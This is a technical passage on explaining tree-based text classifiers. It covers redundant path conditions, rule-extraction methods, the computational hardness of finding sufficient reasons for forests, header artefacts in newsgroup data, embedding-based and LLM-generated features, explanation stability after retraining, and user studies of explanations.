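Whichever word the tree tests first, its presence determines the output. If it is absent, the tree must test the other 19. Some path therefore tests all 20 words, and only the last is present. This path includes 19 conditions for absent words, although the present word is a sufficient reason by itself. With m words, the path is m times as long as the reason. Every tree that computes the function exactly has such a path, so a better training algorithm wouldn't avoid it.

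In the same tree, trimming removes nothing from the path of a message that contains none of the 20 words. The path is just as long, but the message isn't a complaint. All 20 conditions are necessary, because adding any one of the words would change the label. Complaints would therefore get one-word reasons, while all other messages would get lists of 20 missing words. Trees trained on text typically have long runs of missing words, and these can be almost entirely redundant for one class but entirely necessary for the other.

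Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva had already found a redundant condition in a tree with only two tests, which predicts whether someone will play tennis (*On Explaining Decision Trees*, 2020). On a humid, overcast day, the path contains the conditions "high humidity" and "overcast", but "overcast" is enough, because the tree also predicts tennis when the humidity is normal.

### How often paths contain redundant conditions

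Izza and colleagues examined 24 trees that other people had published in textbooks, surveys and research papers, some of them decades old and most with fewer than ten leaves. All 24 have at least one path with a redundant condition, and the share of such paths ranges from 11% to 80%. Making a tree as small as possible doesn't necessarily remove redundant conditions from its paths. In four trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees, the share was between 55% and 75%.

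They also trained new trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. The first is sold as a tool for interpretable models, and they limited its trees to a depth of six. On average, 32.1% of the paths had redundant conditions with the first program and 46.9% with the second. Removing the redundancy from all the paths of a tree took an average of 0.06 seconds for the first program's trees and 0.29 seconds for the second's.

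The effect can be much larger in deep trees. In a thyroid disease tree of depth 48, one path of length 40 had minimal reasons of only five or six conditions. A path of length 10 in another tree had 39 different minimal reasons, each with two to four conditions. A display that shows only one of them gives a correct explanation, but it doesn't show that 38 others are equally correct.

Of the datasets with published results, Spambase, which is made from e-mails, is the closest to text classification. In its shallow tree, 37% of the 32 paths contained redundant conditions, and on average 19% of the features on those paths were redundant. A path of six conditions would typically lose one. These figures may not apply to trees with 5,000 word features and a depth of 20, since longer paths leave more room for redundancy.

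Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. But an untrimmed path still correctly describes what the tree did, and a program can trim it almost instantly. Trimming can hide how confident the tree was. In tree 1, for example, the trimmed reason "not" covers both messages that get 0.6 and messages that get 0.9.

### CHIRPS and LionForests

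Trimming each path separately would still leave hundreds of reasons for each of a forest's predictions. Two methods designed for random forests combine the paths into a single rule per prediction without solving the exact problem.

CHIRPS, which Hatwell, Gaber and Azad introduced in 2020, starts from the paths of the trees that voted for the winning class. Thresholds for numerical features vary from tree to tree, so it groups similar ones. It then looks for frequent fragments, which are conditions or combinations of conditions that occur on many of these paths. Finally, it builds a rule by adding the most important fragments step by step and checking the result against the training data.

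The main measures of such a rule are precision and coverage. Precision is the share of documents meeting the rule's conditions that the forest puts in the same class. Coverage is the share of all documents that meet the conditions. A sufficient reason always has 100% precision, while a rule from CHIRPS may have less.

For "Not good, thanks", the winning paths are "good" with "not" in tree 1, and no "refund" with "not" in tree 2. The most frequent fragment is "not", which occurs on both. Suppose the four words occur independently, with the frequencies shown in the trees: half of the messages contain "good", half contain "not", 20% contain "refund" and 40% contain "thanks". Under averaging, the two candidate rules then compare as follows:

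| Rule for a complaint | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 84% | 50% |
| "not" and "good" | 100% | 25% |

The shorter rule fails only for messages that contain "not" and "thanks" but neither "good" nor "refund". These make up 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 16% of the messages with "not". Which rule is better depends on the purpose, since the shorter rule describes a broad pattern with exceptions and the longer rule describes a narrower pattern without any.

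On nine datasets, Hatwell and colleagues measured rule precision of 0.91 to 0.99 and coverage of 0.04 to 0.54 on new cases. A precision of 0.91 means the forest gives a different class to about one in eleven of the cases the rule covers.

LionForests, by Mollas, Bassiliades and colleagues, also starts from the winning paths, but its rule is meant to guarantee the prediction. In a forest of 500 trees, 251 votes decide a prediction between two classes, so the program can discard winning paths until 251 are left. It clusters similar paths and looks for features that often occur together, so that the paths it keeps test as few different features as possible. The final rule combines all the conditions on these paths. Any case that meets them gets at least 251 votes for the same class.

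The prediction for "Not good, thanks" needs two of the three votes, so LionForests would have to keep both winning paths. Its rule would require "good", "not" and no "refund". Under majority voting, "not" alone is enough, so the other two conditions are redundant. LionForests can drop whole paths, and the features that only those paths test, but it keeps redundant conditions on the remaining paths.

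This could make the rules very long for text. At the average depth of 20.5 that Guillame-Bert and colleagues found for film reviews, 251 paths contain about 5,100 conditions before the program merges repeated ones. Mollas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in *Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (2022). LionForests beat the competing methods on precision and speed but did worse on rule length and coverage.

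A guarantee based on votes also doesn't carry over to a forest that averages, as "Thanks, but it does not work" shows.

### Why the exact problem is hard for forests

A single tree is easy to check because every route to another class is visible as a path. In a forest, the class changes only if a message sends enough trees to the right leaves at the same time. One tree may change its vote only if "late" is present, while another may do so only if it is absent. The program has to find a combination of present and absent words that changes enough votes, or prove that none exists.

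In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) use complexity theory to determine how hard this is. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For an NP-complete problem, one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time. For a coNP-complete problem, the same is true of counterexamples.

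Checking whether a reason is sufficient for a forest's prediction is coNP-complete. One message that keeps the listed words but is assigned a different class proves that the reason isn't sufficient. Proving that no such message exists may require a huge search.

The proof translates logical formulas into forests. Each formula has n clauses, and each clause lists three conditions, such as "contains 'good', contains 'not', lacks 'thanks'". Each clause becomes a small tree that votes for a complaint only if all three conditions hold. Another n − 1 trees always vote for a complaint. A majority of the 2n − 1 trees is n votes, so the forest labels a message a complaint exactly when at least one clause holds.

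This forest calls every possible message a complaint exactly when the formula is always true. Checking whether the formula is always true is a standard coNP-complete problem. It is also equivalent to checking whether an empty list of words is a sufficient reason. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) bases many of its hardness proofs on the problem of checking whether a model gives every input the same class.

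The trees in this construction test only three words each. Making the trees smaller therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the difficulty comes from combining them. Limiting the number of trees helps more, as this summary of the results from Bassan and colleagues shows:

| Task | One tree | Forest of any size | Fixed number of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial |
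| Find a smallest contrastive reason | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-hard |
| Count the inputs that keep the class | polynomial | #P-complete | polynomial |
| Compute Shapley values for the class | polynomial | #P-hard | polynomial |

Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems thought to be harder than NP, because checking a proposed solution can require solving a coNP problem. #P contains problems of counting solutions rather than finding one. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and #P-hard is defined the same way for #P.

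The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for one tree. A minimal reason is often good enough, and finding one takes only one sufficiency check per word. These checks are quick for a tree, but each may be a coNP-complete problem for a forest.

For any fixed number of trees, the case in the table's last column, the running time is polynomial, but the exponent grows with the number of trees. Bassan and colleagues show that this growth is probably unavoidable. A program can go through every combination of one leaf from each tree, discard combinations whose conditions conflict, and add up the votes or values for the rest. The company's forest has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The trees that Guillame-Bert and colleagues trained on short film-review phrases had 1,642 nodes on average, or about 821 leaves. Three such trees have about 550 million combinations, and five have about 370 trillion.

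When explanations are important, one suggestion is to use fewer, deeper trees instead of many shallow ones. This makes the exact calculation easier but loses some of the accuracy that a forest gains by averaging many trees.

Whether a single linear model or a single tree takes less computation to explain depends on the task. Finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time for a linear model but is NP-complete for a tree. Counting the inputs that keep the class and computing Shapley values for the class are #P-complete for a linear model but take polynomial time for a tree. Linear models lose their advantage with sufficient reasons when several are combined, since even checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for an ensemble of two.

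Turning a model into rules doesn't necessarily help either. Ordyniak and colleagues found that certain explanations are harder to compute for decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules, than for decision trees. Rules may be easier to read, but several can apply to the same document, whereas each document follows exactly one path through a tree.

### Shapley values for votes and for averages

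The last row of the table doesn't contradict the speed of TreeSHAP, which explained a model of 1,000 trees in 0.08 seconds, because the two results concern different outputs. TreeSHAP divides up the average or sum of the trees' values, while Bassan and colleagues analyse the final class.

When a forest averages its trees' outputs, each tree can be treated separately, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, however often the trees agree. The company's trees have expected values of 0.55, 0.54 and 0.53, so the forest's expected value is 0.54.

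When the trees vote, however, dependence between them affects the result. With the word frequencies used above, the three trees vote for a complaint on 75%, 60% and 60% of messages. If their votes were independent, the majority would be for a complaint on 72% of messages. The actual figure is 70%, because trees 1 and 2 both depend on "not" and so tend to vote the same way. This figure can't be calculated from the three separate percentages alone. An exact method has to work out how often each possible majority occurs, which becomes a hard counting problem with hundreds of trees.

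The same difficulty arises when a forest averages probabilities and one wants scores for the final label, since the label depends on whether the average crosses one half. TreeSHAP's scores for such a forest correctly divide up the probability of 0.567, but displays often wrongly present them as scores for the decision to call the message a complaint.

### What solvers achieve in practice

Hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular forest may be much easier, so researchers use general-purpose solvers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. To check whether a reason is sufficient, a program writes the forest as a formula, fixes the listed words, and runs the solver to search for a message that gets a different majority vote from the trees. If the solver proves that there is no such message, the reason is sufficient.

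Answer-set programming is an alternative in which the user writes logical rules defining a valid explanation, and a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy them. This makes it easier to add preferences and to list all explanations instead of just one. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) compares its answer-set program with PyXAI, which uses SAT techniques.

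They trained forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of six on 20 public datasets, sampled 100 test cases from each, and allowed 100 seconds per case. Both programs explained every prediction of a single decision tree. For random forests, they finished this share of the cases in time:

| Task | PyXAI | Answer-set program |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | 100% | 57.7% |
| One majority reason | 100% | 98.7% |
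| One contrastive reason | 60.8% | 100% |
| All contrastive reasons | 42.6% | 6.4% |
| All majority reasons | 0.4% | 6.4% |

A majority reason is a stricter kind of sufficient reason, which must guarantee the class in more than half of the trees, each considered separately. In the company's forest, "not" is a majority reason because it fixes the votes of trees 1 and 2. A program can check whether a set of words is a majority reason in polynomial time by examining one tree at a time. A majority reason may be longer than necessary, because the definition excludes sets of words that guarantee a majority even though the trees that supply it vary from message to message.

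A similar shortcut works for boosted trees. The program adds up the lowest value that each tree could give if only the listed words were fixed. If the total is still on the predicted class's side of the threshold, those words guarantee the class. PyXAI found such a reason in every case, while the answer-set program found one in only 20.8% of cases.

The success rates show that a single reason can often be found for forests of this size, despite the hardness results. But 100 trees of depth six is small for text, where forests can have 500 trees with an average depth above 20. The experiment doesn't show how well either program would work on forests that large.

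Listing every reason is much harder and may not help the reader. On seven datasets, the answer-set program found all the majority reasons for at least some cases. The average number per prediction ranged from 1,392 to 133,278, and the average length from about 14 to 213 conditions. Even a minimal reason can therefore be too long to read, and a prediction may have thousands of them.

Contrastive reasons were far shorter. On Dexter, a dataset of Reuters news articles in bag-of-words form, PyXAI found an average of 51 contrastive reasons with about two conditions each in the cases it finished. Many readers will find it more useful to know which two changes would alter the label than to see a list of 30 conditions that guarantee the current label.

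The programs also assume that a random forest combines its trees by majority vote, as Takemura and colleagues define it. The reasons they find may therefore not be sufficient for a forest that averages its trees' outputs.

### Messages that nobody would write

A sufficient reason must hold for every possible row of the table, including rows that no real document could produce. This arguably makes the reasons too long, since a condition may be kept only because dropping it could change the predicted class for one of those unrealistic rows.

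Some combinations of column values are impossible. Suppose a table has columns for "good" and for the sequence "not good", and a path that predicts a complaint finds both. If the tree predicts no complaint whenever "good" is missing, a program that allows every combination will keep both conditions. But a message that contains "not good" must also contain "good", so the "not good" condition is enough.

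Izza and colleagues show how to exclude impossible inputs when explaining a single tree. The user states the constraints as if-then rules, such as "if 'not good' is present, 'good' is present". With rules of this form, finding a minimal reason still takes polynomial time. Excluding inputs never makes a sufficient reason invalid, and it may allow a shorter one.

Other constraints don't fit this form. If a program scales each tf-idf row to length 1, the squares of the row's values must add up to 1. A message then can't have values of 0.8 for "refund" and 0.7 for "late", because their squares add up to 1.13. A method that varies each column freely will still include such rows.

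Most odd messages are possible but very unlikely, and no rule excludes them. One response is to replace the guarantee with a probability. Bassan and colleagues analyse what share of the inputs with the listed values keep the same class. Under averaging, "not" keeps the label "complaint" in seven of the eight combinations of the other three words. With a large vocabulary, however, counting every combination equally is a poor guide to real text. A random row from a table with 5,000 word columns would contain about 2,500 different words, far more than any customer's message.

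CHIRPS avoids this problem by measuring precision on real documents, but that precision then depends on which documents are in the sample and is no longer guaranteed to hold for new ones.

The guarantee matters most when the people writing the documents may try to fool the classifier. Spammers, unlike customers, benefit from sending strange combinations of words if it gets their messages past the filter. A reason that holds even for unnatural messages therefore protects a spam filter in cases that an average over ordinary mail doesn't cover.

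Users can often judge the objection case by case, because a program that keeps a condition has usually found a row that would get a different class without it, and can show them that row. In the company's forest, the program keeps "good" because of a message with "not" and "thanks" but neither "good" nor "refund". A customer could easily have written such a message, for example "Thanks, but it does not work".

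## Correlated words, embeddings and artefacts in the data

Paths, scores and sufficient reasons all describe how a forest uses its features. Even when exact, they can mislead a reader, because they depend on which features were available to the forest and on what its training documents happened to have in common.

### Words that share credit

Suppose many customers copy a template letter that asks for "a refund or reimbursement", so the two words always occur together in the training messages. Their columns are identical, so a split on either word lowers impurity by the same amount. If each split considers a random 70 of 5,000 words, then when one of the two words is available, the other is missing about 98.6% of the time. The tree splits on the available word, and after that the other word can't separate the messages any further. About half of the trees therefore test "refund" and the other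 half test "reimbursement".

Suppose every tree also tests "late". The pair and "late" occur independently, each in half of the messages. A tree gives 0.15 to messages with none of these words, 0.45 to those with only "late", 0.55 to those with only the pair, and 0.85 to those with all three words. The base value is 0.5. A message with all three words then gets these scores:

| | Score if the pair shares one column | Score with separate columns | Effect of deleting the word |
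|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" | +0.20 for the pair | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| "reimbursement" | | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| "late" | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.30 |

Saabas and Shapley values agree here because the two effects add up. With separate columns, "late" ranks first, although asking for money back raises the value more than complaining of lateness does. Deleting one word at a time gives the same ranking, and no single deletion changes the label. Deleting both refund words lowers the value from 0.85 to 0.45, and the classifier no longer labels the message a complaint.

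Adding the two scores restores the +0.20, but someone must first notice that the words belong together. The problem gets worse as the group grows, since ten interchangeable words would each score +0.02.

Researchers have mostly studied this effect in importance measures for the whole model. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) shows theoretically that features carrying the same information divide their group's importance equally, so members of a larger group score lower. Permutation importance, another common measure, is the increase in the model's errors when one column is shuffled. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that this measure falls towards zero faster when more variables are correlated, and that less informative but independent variables can then outrank the correlated ones.

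Adding up the separate permutation importance scores of correlated words can understate their importance as a group. In the experiments in *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014), shuffling a group of positively correlated variables together gave a higher importance than the sum of their separate scores. This can happen when, as in the example above, removing either refund word leaves the label unchanged but removing both changes it. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes detecting the variables correlated with the one being scored and removing them, so that they can't stand in for it. For a single message, the equivalent is to delete all the related words at once.

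A customer who doesn't use the template might write "late" and "refund" but not "reimbursement". Half of the trees then detect the request, while the other half follow the branch for messages without "reimbursement". The two words' scores, +0.10 and −0.10, cancel out, so the forest gives the message 0.65 instead of 0.85. The scores are correct, because the forest has learned to recognise the template letter and only partly recognises the same request in other words.

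### Why the forest learned a split

A path also doesn't record the sense of a word. "The parcel came late" and "I am writing about my late husband's account" both meet the condition "contains 'late'", because the table of words doesn't distinguish the two senses. The path doesn't record why a word predicts a class in the training data either, and the reason may have little to do with the topic.

A well-known example uses two discussion groups from 20 Newsgroups, one on atheism and one on Christianity. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) reports that a 500-tree random forest classified 92.4% of test documents correctly on this task. The forest correctly assigned one test post to the atheism group, with a probability of 0.414 for Christianity. According to LIME, a surrogate method similar to eli5's TextExplainer, the words "Posting", "Host", "NNTP" and "edu" lowered this probability the most.

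Removing "Posting" and "Host" raised that probability from 0.414 to 0.684, which changed the label to the wrong group. The surrogate's weights predicted a rise of 0.29, close to the actual 0.27. This check zeroed the two columns without rescaling the rest of the row, so deleting the words from the text could give a somewhat different figure.

The explanation showed that the forest's correct answer depended on these words. A reader needed outside knowledge to recognise that "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host" come from a line in the message header that identifies the sender's computer and has nothing to do with religion. Because the three words come from the same line, they also share credit, like "refund" and "reimbursement".

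Document counts explain why the forest learned the splits. "Posting" occurs in 21.6% of the training documents, but only two of these belong to the Christian group. The class shares along the decision paths would have shown a similar imbalance, but not whether it reflected a real difference between the groups or an accident of the collection.

The usual check on a classifier did not reveal this quirk, because the test documents share it. "Posting" occurs in almost 20% of them, but again in only two from the Christian group. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a support vector machine that reached 94% accuracy on the same task and relied on the same header words. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

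The deletion test covers only one post, so it doesn't show how much of the forest's 92.4% accuracy comes from headers. Testing the forest on posts without headers would measure this. Testing it on posts from another source would be stricter, since the names of frequent posters would no longer help.

### Exact paths over numbers without meaning

A reader can at least recognise "Posting" as a strange reason for a classification. If the features are embeddings, a decision path might instead contain "dimension 212 ≤ 0.37", which could stand for a header, a topic or a writing style.

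Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2025) faced this problem in *AI for Regulatory Affairs*, where they sorted 42,000 medical devices from a Chinese registry into three risk classes by their descriptions. A BERT model converted each description into 768 numbers. A random forest reached 84% accuracy and XGBoost 86%, compared with 82% for logistic regression and 88% for a convolutional neural network.

Han and colleagues used TreeSHAP to explain the tree ensembles. TreeSHAP divides the output exactly among the dimensions of the embedding, not among words. Regulators usually need reasons in medical or functional terms, so Han and colleagues rate both ensembles at one star out of five for interpretability. They nevertheless conclude that tree ensembles have "strong local/global interpretability" when paired with TreeSHAP. Both statements can be true only if they use "interpretability" in different senses.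 TreeSHAP's scores are faithful to the model, but a regulator can't understand them.

The study explained other models' predictions in terms of words. It used LIME to explain a support vector machine's prediction for a resorbable screw that holds broken bones together. "Screw" pointed to the highest risk class and "fixing" to the middle one. This explanation is far easier to check against the regulations, but it doesn't explain the forest.

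Words can also be uninformative because they are common in more than one class. Han and colleagues list the most probable words in each class under a naive Bayes model, and "product" is near the top for both the middle and the highest class. From the listed values, it is only 1.28 times as likely in the highest class as in the middle one. They also describe an "expert validation", but the experts were language models playing roles such as compliance officer, so it is not evidence of what regulators find useful.

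Scores for embedding dimensions may not single out a few to investigate. *The power of context* (2026) used a random forest on context embeddings to classify Hindi near-synonyms by origin. No dimension stood out, and the scores of the most important one ranged only from −0.10 to +0.06.

One can still measure a word's effect by deleting it from the text, computing a new embedding and running the forest again. This tests the language model and the forest together. Because deleting one word can change all 768 numbers in the embedding, the test doesn't show which words the path's splits correspond to.

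### PEACH and its word clouds

Cao, Han and Chung (2024), in *PEACH*, tried to make trees built on embeddings readable by attaching words to their nodes. They wanted to avoid splits on single words because a word such as "party" could indicate politics or entertainment.

PEACH fine-tunes a language model such as BERT on the classification task and takes a 768-number embedding of each document. It reduces the embeddings to fewer features, for example by averaging strongly correlated dimensions, and trains a decision tree on them. To label a node, PEACH collects the documents that pass through it, removes common words such as "the", and draws a word cloud of the 100 words with the highest tf-idf values. For an individual document, it highlights the words that also occur in the clouds along its path, and marks synonyms in a second colour.

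These clouds describe the documents that reach a node, not the test that the node applies. Every training document passes through the root, so the root's cloud would be the same whatever the root tested. A lower node's cloud depends on the splits above it and would stay the same if the node's own test changed. A new document could contain many of the words in a cloud and still take the other branch, because the tree tests only the averaged dimensions.

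The highlighting can therefore suggest a reason the tree never used. PEACH can also show only adjectives in the word clouds. This makes a tree for film reviews look more like a set of rules about opinions, but it changes only the display.

The clouds are still useful for seeing which documents end up together. In a tree for BBC news articles, they show that the first split keeps business and technology articles in one group. But they are weaker evidence of how well a language model captures meaning. Cao and colleagues take the word "amusing" in a negative node as a sign that one embedding failed to capture sentiment. A cloud ignores context, so the word could equally come from reviews that call a film "not amusing".

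On the BBC articles, PEACH's tree reached 97.5% accuracy with only seven rules, slightly above the 96.9% of the fine-tuned BERT model. Seven rules are enough for five topics because fine-tuning has already arranged the embeddings by topic. The tree's decision path therefore explains only the small step that remains after the language model has done most of the sorting.

The best results on seven of the nine datasets came from forests of five or ten trees, but Cao and colleagues consider forests too crowded to display and recommend showing a single tree. That tree may be a noticeably worse classifier than the one in the main results. On medical abstracts sorted into 23 types of disease, the best single tree scored 56.6% and the best forest 65.1%.

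Twenty-six computer science students and graduates compared PEACH with LIME and Anchors, two word-based methods, and preferred PEACH at least 84.6% of the time. They judged which explanation they trusted more, but were not tested on whether they could tell what a node tested.

### Features named by a language model

Another solution is to have a language model write the features, so that each has a meaning before the tree uses it. *ACT* (Agentic Classification Tree) replaces the test at each node with a yes-or-no question that a language model answers about the text. Each node starts with a generic question. The program shows a language model which texts the question sorted correctly and incorrectly, prompts it for an improved version, and repeats this up to 20 times. It keeps the question that gives the lowest Gini impurity.

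In depth-four ACT trees for diagnosing tuberculosis from patients' descriptions, a path contains about three questions on average. These questions are the tree's actual splits, unlike PEACH's word clouds, and they handle context and negation better than single words do. On film reviews, the ACT trees averaged 95.1% accuracy across four small language models, compared with 66.8% for a tree on tf-idf features. On the tuberculosis descriptions, the ACT trees averaged 72.8%, below the tf-idf tree's 78.8%.

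In the same experiments, a tree trained on concepts that a language model had extracted from the texts did much worse than ACT, averaging 58.1% on film reviews. ACT's advantage therefore probably comes from refining its questions against the training data, which also means that it can learn artefacts. If headers separate two discussion groups, a question about headers will lower impurity as effectively as one about religion.

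A question in plain language at least makes such a reason easier to spot. The researchers compared the seven symptoms in their tuberculosis trees with medical sources and found all but two, shortness of breath and severe pain. The comparison can't show whether these two are useful signs that the sources omit or artefacts of the dataset.

The main weakness is that the answers come from a language model. Anyone can check whether a message contains "refund", but a language model may wrongly answer "yes" to "Does the customer ask for money back?". The path then correctly records the answer the tree received but misdescribes the message. The researchers acknowledge that ACT's answers may be inconsistent. A display should therefore let the reader check each answer against the text.

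Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, note the same risk, since any scoring error goes directly into the classifier's data. Their method uses ten yes-or-no features and logistic regression instead of a tree. On news topics it scored 81.3%, against 80.0% for tf-idf and 89.7% for a language model that classified the articles directly. On seven emotions it scored 41.0%, against 31.3% for tf-idf and 38.7% for the language model. Each test set had only 100 texts, so the small difference from tf-idf on news could easily be chance.

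Barlier and Skrlj (2026) use boosted trees in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*. A large language model proposes about 90 features at a time, such as how much substance a book review has, and gives each a name, a description and a few possible values. A cheaper model assigns the values to every text, and the program keeps up to ten features that improve the predictions. The search was faster when the large model was given pairs of texts that the trees had ranked in the wrong order. On book reviews, three rounds with this feedback beat 15 without it.

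Barlier and Skrlj's most accurate models combine the named features with 50 numbers derived from tf-idf and 50 from embeddings. The named features rank highest by SHAP values, but a path through such a model can still contain tests on numbers without plain meaning, although Barlier and Skrlj describe the result as a fully transparent record of every prediction.

Features written as code avoid the problem of inconsistent answers, because the same text always gets the same value. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, had a language model write each feature as a short Python function for a random forest or a decision tree to use. In one version, the program gives the language model the path to a node and examples of the texts there, and prompts it for a feature that would separate them. Anyone can rerun the functions, but the code can still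 be too long to read. One of their chess models used up to 50,000 lines.

### When retraining changes the explanation

Companies retrain their classifiers as new messages arrive, and retraining can change the explanation for a message even when its label stays the same. If "refund" and "reimbursement" are interchangeable as predictors, a slightly different training sample can replace one with the other in the explanation.

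In *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, Suzuki (2026) measures such changes for single decision trees. The simplest version counts the features that only one of the two paths tests and divides by the total number of features. Suppose tree 1 of the company's forest were the old model and tree 2 its replacement. Both label "Not good, thanks" a complaint, but the old path tests "good" and "not", while the new one tests "refund" and "not". Only one path tests each of "good" and "refund", which are two of the four features, so the change is 0.5.

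A more detailed version compares the range of values that each path allows for every feature:

δ(T₁, T₂, x) = (1/2m) × Σ over features j of [ (l₁ⱼ − l₂ⱼ)² + (u₁ⱼ − u₂ⱼ)² ] / σⱼ²

Here m is the number of features, l and u are the lower and upper limits on the old and new paths, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j. If a path sets no limit, the formula uses the lowest or highest value in the data. Suzuki averages the result over the cases that the old tree classified correctly.

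For text, this version gives rare words a large weight. Suppose a new path adds the condition that a word is absent, which lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.5. If the word occurs in half of the documents, its term in the sum is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. If it occurs in 1% of them, the term is 0.25 / 0.0099, or about 25. Yet the reader usually learns very little from the condition that a rare word is absent.

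Suzuki's training method adds the change in explanations, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the quantity it minimises when training the new tree. In a Spambase example, the old tree learned from 1,000 e-mails and the new one from 2,000. The change was 4.17 with ordinary retraining and 2.35 with Suzuki's method. Two kinds of tree that update as data arrive had changes of 13.23 and 18.83, because they added branches that mostly tested new features.

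Over 100 trials on each of ten datasets, the method consistently kept explanations closer to the old ones than ordinary retraining did. Increasing the weight also reduced the gain in accuracy from the new data. The method doesn't cover forests, where a retrained tree has no particular counterpart in the old model. Suzuki leaves open how much the extra stability helps users in practice.

Stability is also not always desirable. The newsgroups forest classified its post correctly because of the header, so a method that preserves the reasons for correct predictions would help preserve this mistaken reliance on the header. Suzuki lets users choose which cases count, for example only those where they trust the old rule, but they must already know which rules to trust.

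Explanations can differ just as much between two kinds of model trained on the same data. In an early comparison, *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Harris and Grzes scored each feature in a forest by how often it appeared on the paths for a case. For neural networks, they used layer-wise relevance propagation and a method that measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in each feature. They compared the rankings for 100 cases from each of five real datasets, none of which were text.

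Agreement depended heavily on the dataset, and models with similar accuracy did not always give similar explanations. Agreement was strong for a dataset of phishing websites with ten features. In a dataset of glaucoma patients with 66 features and only 170 cases, the full rankings from forests and networks had little in common, although most methods placed the same two features near the top.

Counting the features on decision paths can make uninformative features look important. In simulated data with random labels, some features still ranked well above others, because a tree has to split on some feature even when none predicts the label. Harris and Grzes also suspected that considering only a few features at each split biases the counts, because less important features get used when the best ones are unavailable.

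Models can agree because they learned the same artefact, as the random forest and the support vector machine did when both relied on "Posting". Agreement between the two kinds of model is therefore a weaker reason for trust than the researchers hoped.

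## What people learn from these explanations

A program can check whether contribution scores add up and whether a reason guarantees the label, but researchers need experiments with people to find out whether an explanation helps its reader.

These experiments measure four easily confused outcomes: whether people can predict the model's output, whether they notice its errors, how far they trust it, and how much they like the explanation. For example, the company's forest labels the message "Thanks for nothing" as no complaint. An employee who understands the forest will predict this label, and one who reads the message carefully will see that the label is wrong. A colleague who can do neither may still trust the forest because it is usually right, or like a display because it looks tidy. The study in which 34 people divided credit between two symptoms measured what seemed fair to them, and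 the user studies of forest displays mostly tested whether people could read the display.

The only experiment below that explained a random forest that classified text is in *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects* (Löfström, Löfström and Johansson, 2018). The others used single trees, tabular data or other kinds of text classifier, so their results apply only partly to forests that classify text.

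### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two tests. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an edited version of that input.

Both tests can easily give misleading results. In several earlier experiments, people saw explanations of the same items whose outputs they had to predict, which often reveals the answer. A printed decision path would do this too, because it ends with the leaf's value. People can also score well by ignoring the model and giving the true label, since most models are usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore never explained the items they tested people on, and they chose the data so that the model was right only half the time.

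The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from tabular data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students first made predictions without explanations, then saw explanations produced by one of five methods and made predictions about the same items again.

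On film reviews, accuracy averaged 62.7% before the explanations. The five methods changed it by −1.9 to +3.8 percentage points, with margins of error above nine points. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points (±8.8). Explanations that pointed to a similar example produced the only other clear gain, 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance, so both gains are uncertain.

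Decision paths share a failure with the Anchors method, which looks for a short rule that almost guarantees the prediction. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchors gave the single word "bittersweet" as the rule. When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other changes were made, the network rated the sentence negative. Only seven of 13 answers were correct after the explanations. A rule about sentences with "bittersweet" doesn't cover sentences without it, just as the path of "Not good, thanks" doesn't show what happens without "good". Contrastive reasons do provide this information.

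Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested a method closer to decision paths. They trained decision trees to imitate the final layers of a neural text classifier. To explain a prediction, the method followed the document's path through the tree for the predicted class and listed the phrases that passed the tests. They compared this method with eight others on Amazon product reviews and on scientific abstracts from three fields. The participants were 367 online workers for the reviews and 121 people, mostly with a background in the relevant subjects, for the abstracts.

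There were three tasks. People chose the better of two classifiers from the phrases highlighted for each, guessed a document's class from up to three phrases alone, and classified documents about which the network was unsure. A confident correct answer scored 1, a confident wrong one −1, and hesitant answers half as much. These are the average scores for four of the methods, with the reviews first and the abstracts second:

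| Task | Decision trees | LIME | Relevance propagation, phrases | Random phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better classifier | −0.05 / −0.13 | −0.02 / 0.03 | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.02 / −0.12 |
| Guess the class from phrases | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.12 / 0.29 |
| Classify an uncertain document | 0.10 / −0.11 | 0.02 / −0.02 | 0.08 / 0.17 | −0.01 / 0.02 |

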